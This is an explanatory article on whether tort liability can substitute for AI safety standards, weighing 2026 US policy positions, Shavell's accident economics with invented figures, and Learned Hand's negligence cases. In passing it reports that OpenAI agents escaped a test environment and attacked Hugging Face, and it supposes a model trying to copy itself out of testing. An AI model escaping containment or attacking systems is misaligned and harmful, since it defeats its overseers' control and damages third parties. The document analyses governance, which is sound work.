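# Legal liability as a substitute for AI safety standards

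## What does it mean to use liability in place of a safety standard?

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused. Lawyers call it ex post liability because a court decides it after the harm has happened. Governments usually also control dangerous products through safety standards, which tell makers in advance what they must do. Lawyers call these ex ante standards, and a government can punish a maker who ignores them even if nobody gets hurt. Some officials, investors and legal scholars have proposed relying mostly or entirely on liability, rather than standards, to control advanced AI. Their proposals chiefly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

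### The missing test

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the difficulty of writing a standard, which has to specify what it requires. An elevator code can state the load that a cable must bear, and an inspector can test the cable by hanging that weight from it. Critics of early AI governance objected that nobody had such a test for an AI model, so a law requiring developers to be "safe" would not specify what they had to do.

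In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime" and, in the same testimony, for more "measurement and research on measurement", according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that is hostile to him. His request for more research implies that even a supporter of regulation thought the tests were not yet good enough for such a regime.

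Three years later the complaint was narrower but had not gone away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that centers on a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before a developer releases a model. It warns that whether anybody could enforce the framework would depend on how its terms were defined. It adds that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. These complaints are as much about drafting and staffing as about science. The blogger thezvi came closer to the original objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He favors compulsory risk reports but did not know how anyone would specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

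Another problem is that a standard that fits this year's models may be out of date by the time a legislature passes it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the meeting of AI and politics to the hobbits' attempt to hurry Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

At the end of 2026, frontier developers in the United States worked under safety frameworks they had written themselves and under state laws, such as California's SB 53, that require them to publish these frameworks. Bills to make frameworks, audits and incident reports compulsory were still before Congress in November, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describe. None of this sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Amodei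 was still asking for mandatory safety thresholds, among other things, when he published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

### How a tort case works

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even without a contract between them. For example, a contractor using dynamite to clear rock for a road might crack the foundation of a nearby family's house, which then costs $80,000 to repair.

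If the family sues for negligence, it has to prove four things. The first is that the contractor owed the family a duty of care, which is easy to show here because anyone who sets off explosives near a house can foresee damage to it. The second is that the contractor breached that duty by taking less than due care, the level of precaution that a court finds a reasonable party would have taken. For example, the crew may have used twice the charge the rock needed. The third is that the breach caused the crack, since an old leak might have caused it instead. The fourth is damage, meaning a loss that the court can put a figure on. If the contractor took due care, the family loses the case and has to pay for the foundation repairs itself.

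Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove breach. It still has to prove that the blast cracked the foundation and what the repair cost, but if it does, the contractor pays no matter how careful the crew was. American courts generally apply strict liability to blasting because they consider it dangerous even when done carefully.

Suppose instead that the crew did nothing wrong and a badly made detonator fired too early. The family could then turn to the company that made it. Product liability is a seller's or maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and it is the branch of tort law that American politicians most often reach for when they talk about AI. "At the end of the day, they're a product", Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of AI agents at a hearing on 30 September 2026, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)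 reported. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites.)

The $80,000 is compensatory damages, money that puts the family back where it was. If the contractor behaved badly enough, a court can add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the contractor and deter others. It might do so if the foreman had warned that the charge was too large and the contractor had gone ahead to save a day's wages.

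The town could also have regulated the blasting in advance, by issuing permits that cap the size of a charge within a given distance of a house and sending an inspector with the power to stop the work. A contractor who exceeds the cap breaks the rule even if no house is damaged. But the cap protects people only if the town knows roughly where to set it. Under liability alone the town doesn't need to know this, because the contractor chooses the charge, and the prospect of paying for damage is supposed to make it choose well. This is the main economic argument for liability. The drawback is that no court examines the charge until it has caused damage.

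One statute can also combine the two approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. "Duty of care" is a tort law term that does not by itself set a level of care. Someone would have to decide later how much care is enough, and someone would also have to decide which models are unsafe.

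### "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

Hawley had raised the idea of substitution with the industry as early as May 2023, at one of the first Senate hearings on AI like ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified at the hearing, reprinted the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). After others at the hearing suggested a new agency, Hawley answered that agencies usually end up captured by the industries they are meant to watch, and he asked why Congress should not simply create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by the technology. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought people could already sue under existing laws, though he agreed that clearer ones would be good.

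Marcus objected that lawsuits were too slow and could take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether they were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways they were. Hawley's stronger argument was that the threat of a lawsuit can change behavior before anyone files one, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus accepted the threat as one tool among others, but he worried about gaps in the law, since nobody knew which existing laws applied to harms such as mass-produced misinformation.

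Hawley preferred courts mainly because he distrusted regulators, and he would presumably have distrusted them even if someone had invented a perfect measure of AI safety. In the later debate, people favor liability both because they distrust regulators and because adequate tests are missing. Better testing would answer those who think no standard can yet be written, but not those who expect the companies to write the standard for themselves.

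### Bessent and the liability exemption

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the idea its strongest official backing before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. When Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked what the administration was doing about AI safety, Bessent replied that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He opposed exempting them from liability, "which is what they are asking for". When Vargas pressed him, he warned against "a blank check on liability" and urged both houses of Congress not to consider one.

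On its own, this is an argument against an exemption, and one could accept all of it and still want safety rules. In context it became an argument for substitution, because new rules were not being considered and only liability remained. Bessent told the same committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture". President Donald Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a post in which he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

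Bessent went further in an interview with CNBC a week later. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them, and hundreds of them had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bessent called this the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", as Pringle reported. He said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked and that the government would not be their "liability shield". He asked viewers to imagine a laboratory that announced a 10% chance of extinction and then asked for its liability to be lifted. (Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the chance at no more than 10% within a decade.) The example suits his argument poorly, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

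Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", the 12 September essay that set off the dispute, asked for an antitrust waiver, not an exemption from liability. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on safety measures and a slower pace. "For antitrust reasons", he wrote, the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

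Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree among themselves to restrict what they sell. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic floated the possibility of a coordinated pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that a pact to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation, and that existing exceptions for joint research only partly protect it. An antitrust waiver would shield an agreement by three companies to delay their next models, but it would not stop a hospital from suing one of them over an agent that had shut down its emergency room.

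Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of requests for such a waiver, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company did not think one was necessary for the time being. That dispute was about cartels, but Bessent conflated it with liability for harm when he told the committee that the laboratories were offering to slow down in return for "a waiver on liability".

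OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which developers would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by their models. Wright notes that these include the "death or serious injury of 100 or more people", so the bill would protect developers in the cases that worry people most. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, had a related concern. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his demand that the companies stop pretending to need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He feared that a company could use government approval of its model to defend itself before a jury.

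So the charge fits OpenAI in one state, but it does not fit Amodei's essay. Amodei later rejected the idea in the sequel of 30 November, which thezvi quotes. He wrote that AI legislation should not weaken existing tort liability and that a company should not escape liability simply by complying with that legislation. He also disagreed with those who think liability is enough by itself.

### Three positions, and several meanings of "liable"

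**Liability instead of rules** is the position that Marcus attributed to Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale, and the one people most readily use Bessent's words to support. Its supporters hold that companies that must pay for the damage they cause don't need a regulator to tell them how to avoid it. Marcus replied that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. The investor Mark Cuban pointed out that the position also assumes a government people trust, because somebody still has to pass new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply.

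**Liability at the center, with rules around it**, relies mainly on the courts and uses regulation to help them. By the autumn of 2026 Hawley had moved to something like this. He announced a bill on liability for the acts of AI agents, and he was already sponsoring another that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. Some rules would directly help plaintiffs. At Hawley's September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended that developers preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He wanted these records kept to track what agents do, but they would also be useful to a victim's lawyer.

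**Liability as a gap-filler** is the more modest view that courts should apply existing law until legislators can write something better. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for it at the same hearing, calling the common law, which judges build up from case to case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already be used against AI companies. Comprehensive federal legislation was still absent in December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

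People's actual views fit these positions only loosely. Amodei and Marcus want both rules and liability permanently, rather than one as a stopgap for the other. Ohm wanted Congress to change the law as well as let the courts apply it.

They also mean quite different things by "liable", as the blasting case shows. Hawley described a bill against reckless design, and recklessness ordinarily means ignoring a serious danger that one knows about. Under that test, the family with the cracked foundation would need evidence like the foreman's warning to win. Amodei would have companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is negligence, so the family could win by showing that the charge was too large. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which the family would only have to show that the blast cracked the foundation.

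## Why might liability work when nobody can write the standard?

Ohm wants strict liability for AI developers and Amodei wants negligence. The argument for doing without a safety standard works best under strict liability, because then nobody outside the company has to decide how careful it should have been.

### Choosing how much to spend on safety

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the usual economic model of accidents in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends x on precautions. An accident would cost other people L, and its probability, p(x), falls as the company spends more. The expected loss is the probability times the loss, p(x)L, so a 1% chance of losing $100 counts as $1. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of precaution spending and expected loss, x + p(x)L. That usually means accepting some accidents, because at some point another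 dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $100 billion accident, perhaps because its agents could knock out the power grid of several states. The developer can choose among four levels of precaution. The figures are invented because nobody has reliable real ones.

| Precautions | Cost, x | Probability of accident, p(x) | Expected loss, p(x)L | Total, x + p(x)L |
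|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Basic | $0.5bn | 1% | $1.0bn | $1.5bn |
| Thorough | $1.0bn | 0.4% | $0.4bn | $1.4bn |
| Extreme | $1.3bn | 0.35% | $0.35bn | $1.65bn |

Thorough precautions are the best choice. Moving from basic to thorough precautions costs another $500 million but cuts the expected loss by $600 million. Moving from thorough to extreme precautions costs another $300 million and cuts the expected loss by only $50 million.

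A developer that cared only about money and never had to pay for accidents would take no precautions, because they cost it money and protect only other people. Under strict liability, it pays for both the precautions and the accident, so the totals in the last column become its own expected costs. It chooses thorough precautions because they have the lowest total. No one has to order it to, and no one outside the company needs to know the figures in the table. If the accident happens anyway, the court doesn't have to work out what the developer should have done.

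A regulator could get the same result by requiring thorough precautions, but only if it knew what each level of precaution cost and how much each reduced the risk. Requiring basic precautions instead would leave society $100 million worse off, and requiring extreme ones would leave it $250 million worse off.

A court deciding a negligence case needs the same knowledge as someone writing a standard, because it has to determine how much care was due. A developer pays for its precautions, and also for the accident if it took less than due care. The total it expects to pay therefore depends on how much care it thinks courts will require.

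| Precautions taken | If due care is basic | If due care is thorough | If due care is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Basic | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Thorough | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.4bn |
| Extreme | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn |

If courts treat thorough precautions as due care, taking them is the developer's cheapest choice, and negligence works as well as strict liability. If the developer expects courts to accept basic precautions, it takes only those and saves $500 million, while the public faces a 1% chance of the accident instead of 0.4%. If it expects courts to demand extreme precautions, it takes them, because spending $1.3 billion to escape liability is cheaper than taking thorough precautions and remaining liable.

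Even a court that knows the right level of care can judge only the precautions it can see. Shavell's example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can hardly determine after a crash. Negligence law therefore gives the driver little reason to check often, but strict liability gives the driver a strong one. The AI equivalent might be how carefully an engineer reads the records of a model's odd behavior during testing, since a log might show that someone opened the file but not how much thought they gave it.

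Strict liability also requires less knowledge than a tax on risk. A tax could give the developer much the same incentive by charging it in advance for the expected loss, which would be $400 million for a thorough developer. But to set the tax, the government would need to know p(x), the missing number. Under liability, the government can wait and make the developer pay for the harm that actually occurs, as Shavell points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011).

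All of this assumes that developers work out their expected costs and act on them. Schwartz, who reviewed the evidence on whether tort law deters dangerous conduct, notes that critics have doubted this assumption almost from the start and that economists had not answered them adequately. A company with lawyers and a finance department probably fits the assumption better than a distracted driver does, though a company racing its rivals may not.

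### Careful companies can still do too much

The number of accidents also depends on how much of the risky thing people do, which economists call the activity level. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell showed that negligence and strict liability affect it differently. A careful driver can still hit a pedestrian, and the more she drives, the more likely this becomes. Under negligence, she pays nothing as long as she drives carefully, so she may drive on a whim without considering the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, she pays for the harm to anyone she hits, so she drives only when the trip is worth the risk.

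The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose the developer is preparing three models, and the figures in the first table apply to each. Before the cost of precautions, the first would earn $6 billion, the second $3 billion and the third, a minor variation on the other two, $1.2 billion. Under negligence a thorough developer pays $1 billion per model, so it releases all three and makes $200 million on the last. But the last release also exposes the public to an expected loss of $400 million, which brings its full cost to $1.4 billion, more than it earns. Under strict liability the developer would bear that full cost and stop after two.

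Strict liability would also raise prices. Shavell explains that if taxi firms are strictly liable, they raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents and people take fewer rides. A strictly liable AI developer would likewise have to recover an extra $400 million per model from its customers, and some of them would give up the uses they valued least. Use would fall even if customers didn't know how dangerous the product was, because the price would include the expected cost of the harm.

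Courts could in theory decide how many models are too many, but they would need to know far more than they usually do. They are reluctant to judge how many miles someone should drive because they would have to know what the trips were worth to the driver. According to a blog post from LawAI, a legal think tank, judges are likely to be just as reluctant with AI. They would ask whether a company had used well-established safety techniques, but probably not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Negligence would therefore not cover the decision that matters most to people who think nobody should build certain models yet.

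In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defense of negligence liability for AI, describing negligence as the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. A sufficiently flexible court could ask whether releasing a model was reasonable. To answer, it would need to know the model's benefits and dangers, which is the knowledge a regulator lacks.

Shavell noted a similar problem with safety research. If courts ignore how much research a firm does when they judge whether it took due care, the firm will do too little. This could matter more for AI than for most products, because many of the best precautions may not exist yet. Under a negligence rule that considers only established techniques, a developer gains little legal protection from inventing a better one. Under strict liability, a $200 million research project that cut the risk posed by a thorough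 developer's model from 0.4% to 0.1% would save the developer an expected $300 million, so the developer would fund it.

Even under strict liability, developers wouldn't fund all the research worth doing, because rivals can copy the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists these spillovers among the distortions in the frontier AI industry. A project that cost $500 million and saved five developers $300 million each would bring society a net gain of $1 billion, but no developer would have reason to fund it alone.

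Strict liability can also discourage too much, because the developer bears all the harm but may not collect all the benefit. If the third model also gave hospitals and schools $1 billion of value that they didn't pay for, the release would benefit society overall, but strict liability would stop it. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer studied a version of this problem in which courts and regulators both make mistakes. They found that it may be efficient for regulation to block lawsuits when an activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from a firm that takes too few precautions. That would be the kind of shield Sacks objected to.

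Victims also have less reason to prevent a loss if they will be fully compensated for it. A hospital that lets an AI agent run its emergency systems, for example, might not keep a manual backup if the developer would pay for any failure. Courts can address this by reducing or refusing damages when victims were careless. But they can't easily stop careful victims from exposing themselves to the danger too often. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible.

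He therefore preferred strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. He thought this helped explain why the law applies strict liability to keeping wild animals. Owning a tiger is unusual and dangerous, while the neighbors are just living their lives. Families who lose power because of somebody else's AI agent are in the neighbors' position, but a hospital that bought the agent is partly in the owner's.

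### When is regulation the better choice?

The model so far leaves out several practical problems. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

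Ice on a sidewalk is an easy case for liability. The householder knows about the ice and can usually pay for a broken wrist, the victim knows where she fell, and inspecting every sidewalk after every frost would take far too many inspectors. Liability is harder to rely on when a factory leaks an odorless carcinogen. The neighbors may not know they are breathing it, and by the time they fall ill, they may be unable to prove the cause or the factory may have gone bankrupt. Shavell thought societies broadly choose sensibly, leaving typical accidents to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

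Frontier AI looks more like the factory in two respects. A developer may not have $100 billion to pay in damages, and victims may struggle to prove in court which model harmed them. Either problem leads the developer to count only part of the loss when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Regulators have to check people who will never hurt anybody, whereas courts get involved only after an accident. If thorough developers have an accident with 0.4% of their models, 996 of every 1,000 models never lead to a lawsuit over an accident. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this difference makes even a negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation. It may also explain why courts examine behavior in more detail than regulators do.

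This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because it has so few developers. A government couldn't watch every driver closely, but it could keep a team of engineers inside each of half a dozen companies for a small fraction of the $1 billion that thorough precautions cost in the example. Regulation would have other costs, though. If a review held back a useful model for three months, the delay could easily cost more than the engineers.

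Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Law* (2000) put the cost of delivering a dollar to a victim at more than a dollar in legal fees, time and other expenses. The cost per dollar would probably be lower for one enormous accident than for thousands of car crashes. But an accident with millions of victims, each with a different loss to prove, could still require years of legal work.

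### Do developers know more than the state?

The case for liability in AI rests mostly on the assumption that the developer knows the figures in the first table better than the government does. If the government knew them, it could simply require thorough precautions, and it wouldn't matter whether the developer could pay damages.

A developer surely knows the cost of precautions, such as how many engineers another round of tests would take and what a month's delay would cost in lost sales. It also sees its own test results first, and outsiders may never see them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this secrecy leaves everyone worse off. It looks to the nuclear industry for ways to prevent "strategic overlooking", which roughly means not looking for a danger one would rather not find.

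Strict liability removes one reason for developers to avoid looking for dangers in their models. In a negligence case, a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway may look worse than one that never found it. Under strict liability, both owe the victims the same compensation.

The developer's knowledge of p(x) is much less certain. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* calls on courts to impose strict liability for "creating powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand", and developers are among those who don't understand them. This is a problem for the economic argument, because the ignorance that makes it hard for a government to write a standard also makes it hard for a developer to work out how much to spend.

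Experience doesn't help much in judging precautions against rare disasters. A trucking company that makes thousands of trips a year can tell whether new brakes reduce crashes. If an AI developer took only basic precautions, each release would carry two and a half times the risk of the $100 billion accident that it would with thorough ones. The developer would still have about a 37% chance of releasing 100 models without that accident, and it could easily credit its precautions rather than luck.

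*Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter, points out that liability may not minimize the total cost of accidents when people misjudge p(x). In the example, a developer that underestimates the risk at every level of precaution by just a quarter expects basic precautions to cost it $1.25 billion in total and thorough ones $1.3 billion, so it chooses basic ones. If it thinks the risk is only a third of its true size, it takes no precautions at all. Overestimates do less damage here, because the developer would switch to extreme precautions only if it believed the risk was more than six times its true size. These thresholds depend on the example's figures, but under any figures, a strictly liable developer pays for the accident that happens and chooses its precautions based on the risk it believes in.

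Developers may be too optimistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the industry's distortions. Even people at AI companies who give alarming estimates of the danger, as Hubinger did, can have too much confidence in their own company's precautions. OpenAI presumably expected its closed test environment to contain its agents, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face.

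Competition can make the problem worse even if developers are right on average. If six companies estimate the same risk and each gets it somewhat wrong, the company with the lowest estimate will tend to spend the least on safety and release its model first. The public is then exposed to that company's mistake, however well the other five judged the risk.

A regulator might do no better, since it would hire from the same small pool of experts and read many of the same test results, and the industry might capture it, as Hawley fears. But it wouldn't profit from the release, and it could compare results that rival companies keep from one another. It could use what it learned without writing a full standard, for example by telling an optimistic developer that four competitors had seen the same model behavior and thought it dangerous.

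Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. He was responding to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as useful but secondary and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

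The example partly supports Weil's argument even when developers misjudge the risk. A strictly liable developer that underestimates the risk by a quarter still takes basic precautions, which halve the chance of the accident, whereas a developer with no liability takes none. But a regulator with a better estimate could require thorough precautions and save society another $100 million, so Weil's argument doesn't by itself rule out regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that society generally does better with both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little about risk, and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

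## How does a court decide what care was due when no standard exists?

A court hearing a negligence case must decide how much care was due, even if no legislature or agency has set a standard. It rules only on the defendant before it, and usually on one precaution that the victim's lawyers claim would have prevented the harm. Other companies then learn from the ruling what a court might expect of them. Frontier developers already owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare points out, so courts could develop a standard for AI even if nobody writes one in advance.

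### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known general account of due care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of six barges in New York Harbor, and the row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose. If leaving the barge unattended was careless, its owner would recover less for the loss.

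Judge Learned Hand reviewed more than a dozen cases about unattended vessels, the earliest from 1843, and found no general rule. Judges had blamed one bargeman who went ashore for breakfast but not another who left for four and a half hours on his own business. Hand thought there could be no general rule, because the danger varied with the place and the weather. The care due depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the harm if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if B < PL, meaning that the burden of the precautions is less than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

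Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the harbor was crowded, the January days were short and wartime work was hasty, so the owner should have kept someone aboard the barge during daylight working hours. He did not decide whether someone had to be there at night.

In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, a developer that stops at basic precautions is careless by this formula, because the step to thorough ones costs less than the harm it prevents. A thorough developer is not careless, because going on to extreme precautions would cost an extra $300 million and prevent only $50 million of expected harm. But a jury could easily blame the thorough developer wrongly, by comparing that $300 million with the whole $400 million of expected loss that remains after thorough precautions. Hand didn't have to distinguish the whole expected loss from the part a precaution would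 prevent, because a bargee on board could have prevented the sinking altogether.

In a case about a model release, a court would need to know what further testing would have cost, including revenue lost to delay, and how much it would have reduced the risk. It would also need to know how much harm the developer should have expected. The decision to start a training run is harder to judge because the developer makes it before the model exists. The court would have to work out what the developer could have foreseen about abilities that emerged only during training.

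The court's job is still smaller than a regulator's, because it doesn't have to write a complete safety code. If the victims argue that the developer should have cut its agents off from the internet during a test, the court has to weigh only that precaution, which may turn out to have been a small burden. But it does have to form some view of P, which nobody knows.

### The tugs without working radios

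Courts often look at what other companies in the same business do, which leaves them less of this arithmetic to do. But in a young industry, common practice may be poor or may not exist. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, explained why common practice cannot determine what care was due.

In March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Virginia. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in good weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost its last barge. A station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tugs had taken shelter. The Hooper and the Montrose missed the forecasts because their radios, which belonged to the captains, didn't work properly. No statute required tugs of this type to carry receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that "a whole calling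 may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

The facts of *The T.J. Hooper* were less dramatic than the usual account in American law schools, in which a court overruled an entire industry. A witness for the tugs' side testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe (1931) accepted that their use was close to universal and ruled against the owner partly for that reason. On appeal, Hand saw no general custom because only one company supplied the radios itself, while the others left the matter to their crews. He concluded that if some people had thought the device necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others too slack. His remark that even universal neglect might be no excuse was not necessary to the decision.

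Hand's reasoning suits frontier AI, where practice is also mixed. Suppose one of five developers cuts its agents off from the internet during dangerous tests and the other four don't. A court could still decide that due care required the precaution. If common practice determined due care, the companies could lower their own legal standard by all doing less. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns that competition may already push them to do less, because one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful.

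But a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and everybody understood what it did. Hand also had unusually good evidence that it would have helped, because three of the captains who took shelter explained in court why they had done so. Few AI precautions have a record like that. His reasoning lets a court demand an available precaution before it becomes common, but it helps little with precautions that nobody has invented or shown to work.

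### What could lawyers show a jury?

No federal law sets a general standard of care for AI. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, predicts that courts will base one on industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and later assessments of what a company could have done.

Knowing what precautions a developer's rivals take would help a jury judge whether a precaution was affordable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. He lists safeguards for which only a frontier developer could take the main responsibility, such as monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick into ignoring their safety training. If three developers monitored for illicit requests and the defendant didn't, the defendant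 would have to explain why.

Lawyers could also point to voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported decisions and found that courts almost never accepted compliance with a standard as a complete defense, and rarely found a breach sufficient by itself to make a company liable. In a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the judge let Tesla use an engineering society's classification of automated driving in its defense, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Standards carry more weight in European regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements,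 though that doesn't by itself decide a claim for damages.

A statute can settle what care was due if it requires a specific precaution, because American courts often treat violating a safety statute as a breach of duty in itself. California's SB 53 offers little help here, because a failure to publish a safety framework would prove little about whether a model was safe. Lawfare quotes an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as referring to a developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording would have left courts to decide what reasonable care meant.

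Expert witnesses would have to explain all this to the jury. Victims may struggle to find one who has worked on frontier models and has no ties to the defendant or its competitors. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, describes an approach that would let victims take their case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness if its AI system did something that would count as theft or deceit had a person done it. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer was careless.

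### Does a strict safety policy backfire?

A developer's own safety framework could be the most damaging evidence against it. Suppose a company promised not to release any model that tried to copy itself out of the test environment, then released one that had tried. Victims could use the promise to show that the company foresaw the danger and thought the precaution worth its cost. A court probably wouldn't treat the broken promise as negligence in itself, since a company can promise more than due care requires, but the company would find it hard to explain to a jury.

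A strict policy therefore increases a company's exposure mainly if the company doesn't follow it. A company that does follow it should have fewer accidents, and will have good evidence of care if one happens. A weak policy protects a company less than it might seem to, because victims can compare it with a rival's stricter one, just as the barge owner could point to the tugs with working radios. A company that publishes a strict policy may therefore increase its competitors' exposure as well as its own.

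Still, a developer that isn't sure it can keep a promise has a reason to make a vague one, and SB 53 doesn't specify how ambitious a developer's framework must be. The ALI Adviser expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them, and it doubts that courts could adequately fix this by improving the legal rules.

### Uncertain courts can produce too little care or too much

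A developer has to choose its precautions before it knows how a court will judge them. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Calfee and Craswell studied how this uncertainty affects a company that minimizes its expected costs. They found that it can lead the company to take either too little care or too much. Economists usually cite the 1986 article for this result.

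The table applies their reasoning to the same $100 billion accident. The developer's expected cost is now x + q(x)p(x)L, where q(x) is the chance that it would lose in court after an accident. The table's values for q(x) are invented.

| Precautions taken | Chance of losing, lenient courts | Developer's expected cost | Chance of losing, strict courts | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
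| None | 100% | $2.0bn | 100% | $2.0bn |
| Basic | 40% | $0.9bn | 100% | $1.5bn |
| Thorough | 0% | $1.0bn | 90% | $1.36bn |
| Extreme | 0% | $1.3bn | 0% | $1.3bn |

With lenient courts, the developer stops at basic precautions. Thorough ones would cost another $500 million but save only $400 million in expected damages, because the developer already has a 60% chance of winning. With strict courts, it takes extreme precautions, although thorough ones would be better for society.

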